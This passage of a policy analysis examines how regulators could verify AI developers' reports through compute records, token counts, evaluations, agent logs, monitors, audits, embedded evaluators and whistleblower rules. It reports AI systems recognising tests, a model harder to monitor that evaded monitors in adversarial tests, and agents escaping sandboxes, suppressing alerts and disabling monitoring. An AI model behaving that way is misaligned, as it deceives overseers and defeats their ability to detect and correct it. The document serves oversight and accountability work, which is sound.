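Clusters run scheduling software that records who started each job, when, on how many chips and under what label. Unlike chip-hours, these records can show whether a job was pre-training, reinforcement learning, an experiment or serving customers. But the developer chooses the labels, so they are closer to a declaration than to a measurement.

A simple way to test the job records is to compare them with the chip-hours available. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the job records account for 60 million, the other 12 million might be idle time, failed jobs or unrecorded work. At 40% utilisation, 12 million chip-hours could provide 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for a run above the EU's threshold.

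Automatic data can also show that a label is implausible. Suppose a developer labels a job that ran on 20,000 chips for ten days as an evaluation. The job would use about 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations, enough for the hypothetical model to generate 17 trillion tokens. A test with 1,000 questions and 10,000 tokens per answer needs only 10 million tokens, so the regulator should ask what the rest of the computation was for. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses techniques that could let a company prove specific facts about a job without revealing its code or data.

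Token counts allow a similar check on the computation used to serve customers. If the hypothetical model handled 50 trillion tokens in the month, it used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or roughly a fifth of the cluster's total. If job records assigned half the cluster to customers, the developer would need to explain the difference. The explanation might be innocent, because chips that serve users can sit idle between requests. The calculation has to exclude tokens retrieved from a cache, because they take far less computation.

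Token counts are reliable because companies use them for billing. A rise in reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working out an answer, suggests that users are setting harder tasks or that the model is generating more text for easy ones. The counts don't show what the text says, so regulators can't use them to distinguish a soup recipe from equally long instructions for making a nerve agent.

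### Six ways to monitor a model in use

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for governing models after training, six of which concern monitoring. He calls a mechanism "currently deployable" if a major provider already uses the underlying technology, "near-term" if it needs two or three years of further work, and "speculative" if no working version exists.

| Monitoring mechanism | Rating | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
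| Tokens and usage per request | Currently deployable | Shows volume but not purpose |
| Reasoning and cached tokens | Currently deployable | Shows effort but not content |
| Region that handles each request | Currently deployable | Shows the route but not which chips did the work |
| Account behind each request | Currently deployable | Falls short of a full identity check |
| Type of work, from which parts of the model are active | Near-term | Providers do not share the data |
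| Power and cost per request | Speculative | Providers do not offer energy figures for each request |

Of the 20 mechanisms, including those for verification and enforcement, 15 have commercial technical foundations. This rating means that the technology exists, so it does not show that three-quarters of the problem has a solution. Ansari separately assesses how well each mechanism would withstand adversaries at three levels of capability and in four roles, including developers, users and deployers (the organisations that run a model for others).

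One author finds no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state-level deployer. This is unsurprising for monitoring, because a state that runs a model on its own servers also controls the meters and logs. Several mechanisms work much better against ordinary users, who cannot alter the provider's records.

The ratings give a useful overview but are weak evidence about any single mechanism. Ansari assigned them himself, mostly from the documentation of four providers, and did not test the mechanisms. A second person rated seven of the 20, agreed exactly on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. The standard measure of agreement was 0.74, but 0.53 in a version that counted near-agreement as disagreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

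### Evaluation scores and models that recognise tests

A score shows how one version of a model performed with particular tools, instructions and numbers of attempts. If the model succeeds without cheating, it can do the task, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. For example, a model with a 2% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt will usually fail a single attempt, but has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100.

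A channel can therefore transmit what a model did but not everything it could do, because there is always another prompt, tool or form of extra training to try. Developers can report how much effort went into the tests, and an evaluator can judge whether that effort was enough. A score of zero after an afternoon of testing should count for much less than one after a month.

The model may also recognise that it is taking a test, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts from tests and real use and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one random transcript of each kind, the model would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and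 Google did better than its predecessors.

Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognise a test, and a model that recognises one may not behave differently. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models had a difference in compliance of more than 1%, and another in which models' explicit remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. However, Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed models' behaviour on safety tests by altering the internal signals associated with awareness.

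Test scores have some value even if a model can recognise when it is being tested (evaluation awareness), but regulators cannot tell from the scores alone how much this affects the results. A safe model and a model that behaves well only in tests could both have zero violations in 1,000 trials. Regulators could learn more by comparing tests with real use. If a model misbehaved in 0.1% of tests and 2% of similar real tasks, they would have strong evidence of a problem. Matching rates would provide some reassurance, though a model might also recognise monitoring in real use.

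### Agent logs, monitor alerts and the reasons for an action

A log from a gateway outside an agent's control can show that the agent contacted a certain address at a certain time, but not why. Logs of Anthropic's visa incidents could show a model submitting forms to a government website, but anyone judging those actions also had to know that staff had intended the model to use a practice copy.

The best available clue to why a model acted as it did is often its chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a task. Researchers call a chain of thought monitorable if a reader can detect misbehaviour from it. This clue is becoming less dependable. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and the company's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The model's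 system card, a technical report on its safety, describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

The evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes mostly from adversarial tests, in which testers encourage the model to do so. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card's distinction between these tests and ordinary ones. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was concealing messages in ordinary-looking text, and it reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. It still concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

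Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent it set, because rivals might extend its design until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. A standard measure would also help regulators, who need to know how far to trust each company's monitors.

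Declining monitorability also makes alert counts harder to interpret. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80% of cases, producing 80 flags. If Astra received 40 flags, it could have misbehaved 50 times with the same detection rate, or 100 times with a detection rate of 40%. OpenAI's other tests support the first explanation, but the flag count fits both. Developers should therefore rerun their staged tests of the monitor whenever they change the model, and send the new detection rate with the first month's alerts.

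More detailed logs would rule out some explanations, but choosing among the rest would still require judgement. A program could have sent a regulator the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack within minutes, but someone would still have had to work out what the agents were trying to do, a task METR's team spent days on.

### Models and computers outside the channel

An accurate data feed can still omit the most important activity. The clearest case is an open-weight model, because the developer cannot see what people do with their own copies. Ansari's ratings are based on commercial providers and do not apply to models run on consumer hardware.

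Developers and their customers also use other companies' servers. When a cloud platform sells access to a developer's model, the platform may hold the logs, so the regulator may need a separate agreement with it. A developer can also split training across providers. If it used 4 × 10²⁵ operations at each of three providers to train one model, the total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ would exceed California's threshold, but no single provider would have a record of a run that large. The regulator would need totals for each developer from every provider, and each provider would have to recognise training on its own chips.

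Unreported clusters are a harder problem, because a regulator with perfect data from five sites learns nothing about a sixth. If the channel covered 90,000 of a developer's 100,000 chips, the other 10,000 could still perform just over 10²⁵ operations in 30 days at 40% utilisation, enough to cross the EU's threshold. Developers should therefore state in each report how many of their own and rented chips it covers. Regulators would need audits and outside evidence to find chips that a developer has left out.

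### Users' privacy and what totals conceal

Hardware data reveal little about individual users. Rahman and Tajdari's readings, for example, include no prompts, training data or model weights. Usage data are more sensitive. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not. People ask AI models about their health, debts and marriages, and a government feed of those conversations would intrude far more than most safety questions could justify.

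Sending only totals removes most of this danger, but it also hides patterns. Suppose 1,000 accounts send 3,000 requests about a dangerous toxin in one month. They might be students with similar coursework who sent about three requests each, or 999 accounts might have sent two each and one might have sent 1,002. The developer could reveal the difference without naming anyone by also reporting how many accounts sent more than 100 requests.

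Totals also omit the order of events and the links between them. One person might ask about growing a microbe on Monday, buying equipment on Wednesday and avoiding detection on Friday. Weekly counts by subject would put these requests in three different categories, and no count would change noticeably. The developer can use software to find such sequences and report only their number, but the regulator then depends on the developer's definition of a suspicious sequence.

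Small counts create a conflict between privacy and safety. Statistical agencies often withhold counts of fewer than ten because people in a small group can be easy to identify. Doing the same for AI misuse would hide the first few cases of a new attack, which are the ones a regulator most needs to know about. A reasonable exception would be to report every confirmed serious case but leave out the user's name and exact words.

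An aggregate figure is harder to investigate once the developer has deleted the records behind it. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets approved customers exclude their content from them, while Google's standard period is 90 days. If a regulator questioned a spike in misuse after 60 days, a developer that kept logs for 30 days would have only the monthly total. Developers could preserve the records behind a figure as soon as it crossed an alert threshold. They could withhold the names in those records unless the regulator obtained a legal order.

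### The evidence from each type of data

The second column of the table assumes that the records are genuine and complete.

| Data | What they establish | What they only suggest | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | The most computation the listed chips could have done | Whether a very large run was likely | How the developer divided the total between training, experiments and users |
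| Power | How much energy the site used, and when | Whether the declared amount and type of work are plausible | The exact amount of computation, and its purpose |
| Network traffic | Which machines exchanged data, and how much | Large-scale training, or theft of weights | The content of encrypted traffic |
| Job records | What the developer recorded about each job | The purpose of the work | Whether the labels are true |
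| Evaluation scores | How one version performed under stated conditions | How it will perform on similar tasks | Its full ability, and its behaviour when it does not expect a test |
| Token counts | How much text the model processed and produced | Greater use, harder tasks or more automation | Whether the content was harmful |
| Agent logs | Which recorded actions an agent took | What it was trying to achieve | Why it acted, and what it did outside the log |
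| Monitor alerts | How many events the monitor flagged | Whether misbehaviour is rising or falling | How much the monitor missed |

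## Checking, protecting and acting on the data

The table above is based on the assumption that a developer's records are genuine and complete, but a regulator usually cannot confirm this for itself. Suppose a developer's agents contacted 50 outside systems in March, but the developer reported 40. The cause could be an error (an engineer miscounted), an omission (the company forgot to search one of its clusters) or deceit (someone deleted the records of ten contacts to avoid an investigation). A check that exposes one of these causes may miss the others.

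| Check | Error | Omission | Deceit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logs | Good: anyone can recount | Poor: an unlogged event leaves no entry | Good, if nobody can alter the logs unnoticed |
| Records held by suppliers and victims | Good | Good | Good, unless the other party helps to hide it |
| Audits | Good | Fair: auditors examine only some areas | Fair: a careful forgery can pass |
| Evaluators inside the company | Good | Good, if they choose where to look | Fair: managers can steer them away |
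| Whistleblowers | Poor: staff rarely notice a wrong total | Good | Good |
| Penalties for false statements | Fair: they encourage checking | Fair, if the law requires a search | They deter deceit but do not detect it |

### What developers should keep

The federal guidance of October 2026 includes a list of evidence to preserve after an incident. According to National Law Review, it covers:

- model weights and intermediate checkpoints
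- the environments in which the agents worked
- sandbox and network logs
- actions and tool calls that the system rejected

Developers should keep these to the extent an investigation needs them. They should also keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that would let someone reconstruct an agent's actions, tool calls and reasoning.

Investigators who have the weights and environments can rerun the task 1,000 times. If the agent escapes in 30 of those runs, they would know that the original escape was not a fluke, even if none of the reruns matched it exactly. Rejected actions show what an agent was trying to do before it found a way that worked.

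This voluntary list helps only once a developer knows about an incident, and in some cases in 2026 developers took months to find out. GovAI recommends that reporting laws specify which data developers must preserve. Requiring them to keep agents' logs for at least one year would have covered every detection delay described earlier. Storage need not be expensive. A developer with a million one-megabyte transcripts a day would accumulate 365 terabytes in a year. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing that much would cost about $88,000 a year.

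Long retention conflicts with privacy rules that require companies to delete personal data. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the two before an incident. Companies could do this by keeping transcripts from training and testing, which contain few customer conversations, longer than transcripts from public products.

The choice of items also affects which failures investigators can see. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines*, a company newsletter, describes SAFE, a proposal that lists nine categories of evidence, including agents' identities, their permissions and any human approvals. Without a record of approvals, an investigator might be unable to tell whether an agent exceeded its authority or an employee let it proceed.

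Identifying the agent is especially hard when the victim finds the attack first, as Hugging Face did. GovAI wants the rules to require more reliable attribution of agents. Developers could give every agent an identifier and record each outside address it contacts, so that a victim's log could be matched against theirs. Attaching an identifier to the agent's traffic would help less, because traffic from an agent that escapes through an unexpected route may not carry it.

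### Records that the developer does not control

Cloud providers' bills are a useful check on a developer's reports because the providers have their own reasons to count accurately. If a developer reports 60 million rented chip-hours and its providers billed it for 75 million, the regulator can ask about the other 15 million. To hide a project run on rented chips, the developer would need the provider to falsify its accounts too. Bills do not cover chips that the developer owns, so the regulator would need purchase records and electricity data for those.

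Logs from the systems that agents enter provide a similar check on incidents. TechRadar points out that the system writes its own log, whereas the agent's account of what it did is only a claim. Outside evidence has already exposed omissions by AI companies, which disclosed some breakouts only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

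A regulator can use the two sets of records to estimate how many incidents nobody has reported. Ecologists use the same method to count animals:

estimated total = developer's count × outsiders' count ÷ number on both lists

Suppose a developer reports 40 break-ins by its agents, victims report 30, and 12 are on both lists. The developer found 12 of the victims' 30, or 40%. If it found the same share of all break-ins, there were 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100, and 42 of them are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because an obvious break-in is more likely than a subtle one to be on both lists. The estimate is also rough because the overlap is small, but it would justify a wider search.

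### Audits and independent investigations

An auditor can find errors and fabrications by tracing each figure in a report back to the logs, and can find omissions by starting from the logs and checking whether each serious event was reported. A regulator should require both checks, because an auditor who sees only the reported incidents won't find the missing ones.

Illinois's frontier safety law, SB 315, includes an audit duty, while the FRONTIER Act's annual audits are still only proposed. Under the Act's July text, the organisations that verify very large developers, of which there are about five, would have 72 hours to refer a catastrophic risk to the government. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether the auditors remained independent of the industry.

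People disagree over who should do this work. ARI would start with government examiners because it sees no healthy market of private verifiers yet. A standing team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would examine each developer. Accredited private firms could take over some of the work later. Two firms would then examine each area of risk, and the government would assign one of them so that a developer could not choose both. Government examiners would always decide whether a developer's safety framework was good enough, as opposed to whether the developer had followed it.

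The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier companies. It also says that an understaffed agency would have little influence under a proposed framework that requires a government evaluation before release. The evaluators could not block a release, and the developer could proceed if the evaluators missed a deadline.

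Scheduled audits are a poor way to find out why a particular incident happened. GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Even the EU's rules do not require such investigations. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI's agreement and did not assess the quality of the company's safeguards.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022 to investigate major cybersecurity breaches, was not established by statute and could not issue subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence. The government dissolved it in January 2025 while it was investigating a breach of telecommunications companies. An AI investigator that relied on an executive order could be dissolved in the same way.

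### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside testers often saw only a finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose earlier in development. Pre-release tests also reveal little about a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use.

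In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. The agreements that followed differ considerably.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
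| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological risks in the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their controls, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; restrictions on using what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Only that run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of tests for misalignment | Six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
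| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer to the promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its assessments. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what was redacted.

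Excluding model architecture could still matter, because if a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to read, an evaluator who cannot examine the design may be unable to explain why. NDTV reports that disputes often arise because the same information can be both valuable intellectual property and evidence of risk.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named its four evaluators on 16 November. They can see internal checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems as each project requires, but they cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments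 exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

These limits hinder the detection of deceit more than the detection of error. An evaluator with the source code can recalculate a wrong figure, but an employee who knows that managers are hiding something has no private way to tell Apollo. According to thezvi, Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. It may, however, say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential.

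thezvi concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment, and notes that none of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety practices. That seems a fair judgement on the published terms, although the projects could still produce valuable findings. A regulator could make more of both companies' schemes by asking the evaluators to confirm particular figures in the routine reports, such as the detection rate of a monitor.

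Independence is another difficulty, because the companies choose their evaluators. Anthropic's announcement says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Its first named evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may be large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but a regulator would have good reason to prefer an evaluator with no other business ties to the company.

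### Whistleblowers and false statements

Deceit usually requires several people to keep quiet, so employees are often the best source of evidence. California's SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting such dangers. SB 53 might not protect an engineer on another team who happened to see a falsified log.

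The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let members of the public, including employees, send confidential incident reports to the government, but it would not protect employees from being fired for reporting. ARI's plan would protect whistleblowers by statute and allow their reports to trigger a special examination. Triggering an examination is the right use for a tip, because one employee may misunderstand an event or know only part of it.

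Penalties give companies a reason to be truthful even when nobody is checking, provided that the penalties are large enough:

expected penalty = chance of detection × size of penalty

Suppose a developer could avoid a $100 million delay by filing a false report, and sees a 20% chance of being caught. SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, so the expected penalty for one false statement is at most $200,000, far less than the developer would gain. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request can bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, so the expected penalty could be as high as $300 million, which is more than the delay would cost.

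In the United States, knowingly making a materially false statement to the federal government is also a crime, even in a voluntary report. The law doesn't punish a developer for staying silent, and a prosecutor has to prove intent. Honest errors need gentler treatment, or staff will hesitate to correct them. A regulator could waive any penalty for a mistake that the developer finds and corrects on its own within, say, 30 days.

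### Protecting what developers send

A regulator must protect trade secrets and any details that could cause harm if leaked, including unpatched security flaws, weaknesses in monitors, the location of model weights and the names of whistleblowers. Dates, incident counts and the fact that an auditor disagreed with a company are much safer to publish.

A regulator's database of every developer's findings would be an attractive target. Someone who broke into it could learn how to escape from 15 companies' test environments, whereas a break-in at one developer would reveal only that developer's flaws. The regulator should therefore keep a short record of each finding and leave the technical details with the developer or its auditor. If it also stored a hash of the full document, it could later confirm that nobody had changed the text. Officials who needed the details to warn victims could delete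 them after the repair, unless an investigation still required them.

Companies can also withhold information under legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made for legal advice. National Law Review notes that the October guidance does not address privilege, and advises companies to conduct investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. Doing so could keep a company's analysis of its own failure from the regulator. But privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so a reporting rule could list facts the developer must always provide, such as the logs, the timeline and the steps taken to contain the agent. The law could also state that giving a privileged analysis to the regulator does not entitle anyone else to see it, which would make companies more willing to share it.

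### Whether a report can be used against its author

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets certain conditions, such as reporting promptly. Kolt and colleagues suggest one to protect developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, and GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours. The Frontier Model Forum argues that information sharing quickly becomes less valuable when companies fear penalties or lawsuits.

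Aviation has long used this approach. Pilots can send safety reports to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates them. NASA removes identifying details before anyone else sees a report and returns proof of filing, according to TinyFish. Pilots who promptly report a near miss are usually protected from discipline. Anonymity would be harder in AI because there are so few frontier developers that a description of a model could identify its owner.

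The Institute for Security and Technology makes the opposing argument that liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, would give companies their main reason to take their other obligations seriously. A company that could escape responsibility for a disaster by filing a form would have less reason to prevent it.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI provides evidence for both sides. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and issued a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. He sued on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not under SB 53. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies partly on OpenAI's admission to his office that it had lost control of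 agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure that internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Lawyers at other AI companies may conclude that candour increases legal risk. Yet the complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If so, the threat of liability did not make OpenAI candid, but a broad safe harbour might have prevented the state from using the little information it had. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer faces. No court has tested the allegations.

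A narrow safe harbour would avoid most of this conflict by barring courts from treating a prompt, complete report as evidence of fault. Victims and prosecutors could still prove their case from logs, witnesses and their own records. A developer that reported late or lied would lose the protection. Companies would remain liable for the harm, but their engineers could describe it plainly in the report.

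Near misses would be the best place to pilot the protection, because few people would have a claim for damages that it could weaken. After a year, the regulator could see whether developers were reporting more often or in more detail. Kolt and colleagues propose a different incentive for voluntary schemes, in which developers pay a sum in advance and get it back gradually as they take part in good faith. This would reward participation without limiting anyone's right to sue.

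### From a question to an order

The Frontier Model Forum warns that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond, and recommends designated staff and clear protocols. Staffing an emergency line around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Covering leave and sickness raises this to five or six people. If each cost $200,000 a year, six would cost $1.2 million, or 12% of the annual budget of CAISSI, the federal centre that receives voluntary reports.

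The regulator should also commit to response times, because without some limit a developer cannot tell whether anyone has read its warning. For an emergency notice, software could send a receipt at once, and an officer could reply within 30 minutes to say who is handling the case and when the next call will be. For a routine report, it would be enough for the regulator to send a receipt within one working day and any questions within 30 days. These times are suggestions.

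After that, the response should become stronger only as the evidence or danger requires. The table shows who can take each step under current law.

| Step | When to use it | European Union | California | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | A figure is missing or inconsistent | The Commission can demand documents and information | The attorney general can issue a subpoena | Agencies can ask, but have no general power over AI safety data |
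| Inspection | The answer is inadequate, or the risk is serious | The Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts | No standing right to inspect, though an investigation can seek evidence | Mostly voluntary; the Federal Trade Commission can investigate unfair or deceptive practices |
| Order | A serious danger continues | The Commission can call for safeguards, restriction or withdrawal, and fine a company that refuses | A court can issue an order at the attorney general's request | No dedicated statutory power |

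Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act give the EU the most complete set of powers. The strongest of these concern a model's availability on the market, so it is less clear whether the Commission could stop an experiment with a model that a company never sells, such as the one behind the Medicare breach.

The federal position is less orderly than the table suggests. According to ARI's plan, published in August, the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. A company facing such criteria cannot know which figure would lead to a restriction, so it has little reason to agree on thresholds in advance.

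The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and for a further 90 days under a final order. Each day of violation could carry a penalty of up to $10 million. But the July text gives the office that receives incident reports no power to demand documents. Apart from scheduled audits, officials would have few options between asking questions and ordering a suspension, so they might do too little or too much.

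ARI's version would add an examination prompted by an incident and involve courts earlier. An emergency order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. These limits guard better against misuse of the power, but three days is very little time to build a technical case. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI studying transcripts that the company had already preserved. The government could meet such a deadline only if the developer had kept the right logs and both sides had already agreed how to hand them over.

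A regulator's work should continue after the danger has passed. GovAI recommends that developers submit plans to fix the failures behind an incident, that someone check the repairs, and that the lessons reach the rest of the industry. The October guidance suggests replaying the agent's actions to test whether the new controls would have caught them. A regulator could ask for the result before closing the case.

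### Alerts to other governments

Some incidents affect countries whose governments have no relationship with the developer. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, propose eight tests, applied in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Is it within scope? Military uses, for example, are not.
3. Does it involve an immediate trigger, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, or a developer's loss of control?
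4. Should officials assess it alone or as part of a pattern?
5. How severe is the harm on a five-level scale?
6. If the harm is below the threshold, does containing it still require several countries to cooperate?
7. Could irreversible harm have consequences beyond the country affected?
8. If there was no harm, did a near miss reveal a weakness that other developers or countries may share?

An immediate trigger leads to an international alert before anyone has confirmed harm, because there may be little time to intervene. The Medicare breach would probably have met the third test as a loss of control. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach to an American regulator within a day of recording it on 12 August, that regulator could have warned its Australian counterpart about four weeks before OpenAI's email.

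Gomez and Machado compared their tests with the EU AI Act and SB 53 and found three ways in which escalation rules can miss incidents. Some rules apply only after harm is confirmed, but a developer whose weights are stolen may never see what the thief does with them. Others cover each event separately. If ten countries each recorded three similar break-ins, officials in each country might judge them too minor for an alert, even though there were 30 in total. Rules can also depend on legal phrases that are hard to apply quickly, such as an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Officials could agree on measurable substitutes beforehand and test them in exercises based on real incidents.

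The framework's test for patterns is the hardest to put into practice because it needs comparable data from several developers and countries. Even that data would not reveal every threat. Gomez and Machado found that some state-run influence campaigns had produced no signal in any developer's systems, and that only intelligence agencies and journalists had detected them. Governments would therefore need to send warnings to AI regulators as well as receive warnings from them. The first alert about an unrepaired security flaw could name the affected system and a contact but leave out the method of attack.
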